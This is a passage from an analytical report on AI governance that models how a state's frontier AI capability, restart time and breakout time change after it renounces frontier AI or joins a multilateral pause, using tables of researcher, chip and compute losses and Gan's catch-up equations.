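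The data aren't good enough to show which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training, every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate for the same company and year that 90 percent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu accept that their second result could be badly wrong if it changed.

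*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* suggests how the weighted product and the weakest-input rule could both be partly true. It treats research as a list of tasks that all have to be done, each by a person or by an AI system running on chips. Chips can replace people on the tasks AI does well, but the remaining tasks still limit the project. For a state repeating an old training run, the weighted product seems more accurate, because most tasks are well documented and experiments need little compute. At the current frontier, the weakest-input rule is more accurate, because ideas need testing in very large runs.

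### A state with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips

Suppose a state has 1,000 frontier researchers and 100,000 H100-class chips when it renounces frontier AI, while other states continue. It then hires nobody from abroad and buys no chips. In the slow-loss case, the team stays together and trains smaller models, while in the fast-loss case many people leave and the rest adapt existing models for customers. The rates come from the evidence on each input, except for the fast loss of data and the later slowdowns in growth, which are assumptions.

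| Assumption | Slow loss | Fast loss |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who leave | 8% in the first year, then 5% a year | 25% in the first year, then 15% a year |
| Know-how lost by those who stay | 5% a year | 25% a year |
| Chips that fail permanently | 2% a year | 9% a year |
| Usable data lost | None | 5% a year |
| Progress in methods elsewhere | Threefold a year, 90% absorbed | Sixfold a year, half absorbed |
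| World compute | Grows 2.5-fold a year for five years, then 1.5-fold | Same |
| Rivals' research staff | Doubles yearly for five years, then stays constant | Same |

The 9 percent rate for chips is a pessimistic limit because it counts temporary faults as permanent. The figure for rivals' staff is the low end of the twofold to threefold yearly growth that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports for leading laboratories. Those headcounts include sales and administrative staff, so research teams may have grown more slowly.

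The next table shows what remains in absolute terms, with the slow-loss figure first in each cell.

| What remains | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 920 / 750 | 830 / 542 | 749 / 392 | 580 / 174 |
| Know-how of those who stay | 95% / 75% | 86% / 42% | 77% / 24% | 60% / 6% |
| Working chips | 98,000 / 91,000 | 94,100 / 75,400 | 90,400 / 62,400 | 81,700 / 38,900 |
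| Usable data | 100% / 95% | 100% / 86% | 100% / 77% | 100% / 60% |
| All inputs, weakest-input rule | 92% / 75% | 83% / 42% | 75% / 24% | 58% / 6% |
| All inputs, weighted product | 97% / 86% | 92% / 66% | 87% / 51% | 76% / 26% |

If losses are slow, the choice of rule hardly matters for the first few years. If they are fast, the weighted product is twice the weakest input after five years and more than four times it after ten, because the surviving chips and data partly offset the loss of people and skill in the product.

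Both rules are flawed when they treat talent and know-how as separate inputs, because the researchers hold the know-how and the two losses multiply. In the fast-loss case, the 392 researchers left after five years have the combined know-how of about 93 fully skilled researchers, and the 174 left after ten years have that of about ten. In the slow-loss case, those who remain are equivalent to 580 fully skilled researchers after five years and 347 after ten.

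The state's remaining capability depends heavily on σ. After five years of fast loss, the state has 62 percent of its chips and 9 percent of its experienced labour. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, it retains 41 percent of its capability under Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of σ, and 9 percent if σ is zero.

In relative terms, much less is left in either case.

| Compared with | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
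|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' research staff | 46% / 38% | 10% / 7% | 2.3% / 1.2% | 1.8% / 0.5% |
| World compute | 39% / 36% | 6.0% / 4.8% | 0.9% / 0.6% | 0.11% / 0.05% |
| Efficiency of current methods | 90% / 41% | 72% / 7% | 58% / 1.1% | 33% / 0.01% |

Each percentage is relative to the state's own starting position. In the fast-loss case, for example, the state would have 62,400 of its original 100,000 chips after five years, but its share of the world's compute would be only 0.6 percent of what it was, falling from less than 0.7 percent to about 0.004 percent. The table has no row for data because nobody has measured how fast frontier developers' data improves.

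However the other inputs combine, compute and the efficiency of methods multiply, because a method that is half as efficient needs twice as many operations for the same result. After five years, the state's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods is about 1/190 of its former relative level in the slow-loss case and 1/14,000 in the fast-loss case. The ten-year fast-loss figure for methods deserves little weight because it extrapolates a rate that nobody has observed for that long.

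### Which input sets the pace

A state that decides to resume can repair its cluster, recall its engineers and renew its data at the same time, but training can't start until the slowest of these is finished:

restart time = longest preparation time + time for training and later refinement

The inputs are not fully independent, since engineers need a working cluster to practise on. But they can start on a small one, so this adds little time. The table applies the formula to the example state after five years. Its ranges are judgements. The old frontier is the state's own last model, and the current frontier is the best model in the world on the date the state resumes.

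| Step | Old frontier, slow loss | Old frontier, fast loss | Current frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working cluster | 1–2 months | 3–6 months | 12–48 months |
| Team back in practice | 2–3 months | 9–18 months | 6–18 months |
| Training and refinement | 2–4 months | 3–6 months | 6–9 months |
| Restart time | 4–7 months | 12–24 months | 18–57 months |

The time needed to return to the old frontier depends mainly on people. Suppose the last model before the renunciation used all 100,000 chips for three months. Without better methods, the same run would take about 100 days on the chips left in the slow-loss case and 146 days in the fast-loss case. If methods improve threefold a year and the team absorbs 90 percent of that progress, it needs 140 times less compute after five years, and the run takes less than a day. In the fast-loss case it takes about two days.

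The savings might be even larger. MIRI expects the compute needed to repeat an old result to fall about 20-fold in the next year, less than its 60-fold estimate for past years, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold. A critic who thought the method unreliable still predicted a 13-fold fall for one level of capability. Some of this saving would depend on access to stronger models.

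If most progress comes from using known methods at larger scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues, the old run would need only slightly less compute than before and might still take two months. Even then, the team's preparation would take longer than the run itself. These restart times measure how soon the state could train such a model itself, not how soon it could download one.

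After one year, the state would need only a few months to get back to the old frontier in either case, because most of its former team would still be in the country and would remember the work. After ten years in the fast-loss case, it would have the experience of about ten researchers left and would have to train most of its team from published methods, so a restart time of two to four years seems more realistic.

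### Chasing a moving frontier

How fast a state can reach the current frontier depends mainly on new chips and electricity. If the largest clusters grow only as fast as world compute, after five years the state would need about 9.8 million H100 equivalents to regain the relative position its original 100,000 chips gave it. A training run that takes such a cluster three months would take 27 years on the 90,400 chips left in the slow-loss case and 39 years on the 62,400 left in the fast-loss case. The gap could be wider, because the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the run would take more than 800 years on the surviving chips.

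The old site would not have enough power either. At the world average, 100,000 H100s need roughly 70 megawatts. If chips become a third more efficient each year, the new cluster would need about 1.5 gigawatts, or 23 times as much. Quartz (2026) gives a build time of 12 months for Colossus 2 in Memphis, the fastest of five such sites due to open in 2026, and few states could match that. Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell of a data centre in most American markets and an average wait of four years for power. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that the time needed to get power matters more than energy costs or tax incentives.

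Meanwhile, the frontier keeps moving. If the state takes two years to build a cluster that would have been competitive when ordered, competitive clusters will be about six times larger by the time it finishes. It has to size its order for the frontier at completion, so an estimate based on today's frontier will be too low. It would also need compute for experiments. If experiments take up 90 percent of research and development compute, as they reportedly did at OpenAI in 2024, a state that budgets only for the final training run could need ten times the compute it planned for.

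Copying would help with methods, but probably not enough for the state to draw level. In the simple version of Gan's model, with a for the follower's own research speed and δ for the monthly rate of diffusion, the gap behind a leader that keeps advancing at speed ν moves towards

G* = (ν − a)/δ

When the follower's own research is slower than the leader's, G* is positive and the follower never catches up. Gan's values for a follower are own research at 13 percent of the leader's speed and diffusion of 10.6 percent a month, which give a steady gap of about eight months. With these values, a state that started five years behind would be almost two years behind after one year of work and one year behind after two. The equation leaves out the chips needed to use copied methods, so it understates the gap for a state still waiting for a grid connection. It still suggests that even a good restart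 would likely leave the state a steady distance behind the leaders.

### When every state pauses

If all the leading states stop together, there is no moving frontier to chase. Gan's November 2026 model describes this case for a leader and a follower. The full equation for the follower's speed is

dB/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(B)/φ(0) + δ(F − B)

Here B is the follower's capability and F is the leader's, which stays constant during the pause. The first term is the follower's own research, and the second is diffusion. The research term grows at the rate γ as the country installs more chips, and φ accounts for the help that AI models give to AI research, which increases as the models get stronger.

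With an assumed lag of six months, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year of compliance and 5.74 after two. The capability gap doesn't change, because neither country does any frontier training during the pause. But the follower's compute grows 16-fold over the two years, which makes its own research four times as fast under the model's square-root rule.

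Latent capability can therefore grow during a pause. A pause stops countries from using chips for frontier training, but they can still buy chips to serve customers or do permitted research, and those chips can later be used for frontier training. The follower's research becomes four times as fast, but its catch-up time only halves because diffusion does not depend on the follower's chips. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would need 6 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 1.71 months after two years.

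The leader benefits too. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an earlier paper by Gan, a laboratory that pauses resumes with more compute and passes later milestones faster than it otherwise would have. The size of the effect follows from the numbers above. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms the best human experts. If research capacity doubles every year, the total amount of research this takes is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83. A leader that pauses for the first 12 months finishes in month t, where

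2^(t/12) − 2^(12/12) = 1.83

This gives t = 23.2 months. A one-year pause delays the result by only about five months, because the work after the restart takes 11 months instead of 18. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute under an agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends.

Gan fitted the model to a scenario and describes the calibration as illustrative. The model's follower does its own research at 13 percent of the leader's speed. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, that is the speed 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support, which looks too low for the real United States and China. China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022, enough under the same rule to support research at 37 percent of the leader's speed. For followers of roughly that strength, Gan's results start at about eight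 or nine months and fall to about three after two years. The exact times are uncertain, but they shrink as compute grows in every variation Gan tries.

### Freezing the chips as well

The growth comes entirely from new chips. With γ set to zero in the equation, the follower needs about 15 months to reach the frozen frontier, whether it breaks the agreement on the first day or two years later. That is three months longer than in Gan's version for a first-day break, because the follower can no longer add chips while it catches up.

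A crude way to account for researchers who leave or forget is to assume that the follower's own research slows in proportion to its loss of experienced labour. If the follower loses 10 percent of its researchers and 10 percent of the remaining know-how in each year of a joint pause, its experienced labour falls by 19 percent a year. The table shows the resulting catch-up times; only the first row is Gan's.

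| Conditions during the pause | Breakout on the first day | Breakout after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips grow, people and skills stay intact | 12 months | 5.7 months |
| Chips grow, experienced labour falls 19% a year | 13 months | 8 months |
| Chips frozen, people and skills stay intact | 15 months | 15 months |
| Chips frozen, experienced labour falls 19% a year | 16–17 months | 20 months |

When the number of chips keeps growing, the increase outweighs a fairly serious loss of people. This assumes that more chips can make up for fewer researchers. If they can't, and researchers are the scarcest input, extra chips add nothing to the follower's own research. The last row then applies even while the country keeps installing hardware, and latent capability shrinks. Whether breaking a joint pause becomes faster or slower over time therefore depends on σ, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

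Better methods could undo much of the benefit of freezing the chips, since a threefold yearly improvement in methods helps a state reach a fixed level of capability almost as much as the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Gan assumes. *The Closing Window* (2026) also warns of dangerous training on small, unmonitored clusters, but that danger may come more slowly than the usual rates of improvement suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that a decade of new methods may have made very small runs, of about 10^16 operations, only 20 times more efficient, a smaller gain than hardware made over the same period.

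Negotiators could also reduce the number of chips. *AI Breakout Time* (2026), an essay modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, proposes that a pause should keep even a skilled and well-funded team two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, and that tighter limits on chips could make up for allowing stronger models. In Gan's equation with frozen chips and no loss of people, the follower's chips would have to be cut to about a ninth to lengthen its 15 months to 24. The cut is this deep because research speed falls only with the square root of compute and diffusion doesn't fall at all. The dangerous capabilities in the essay are harder to reach than the frontier at which the leader stopped, so a smaller cut might be enough to keep a state two years away from them.
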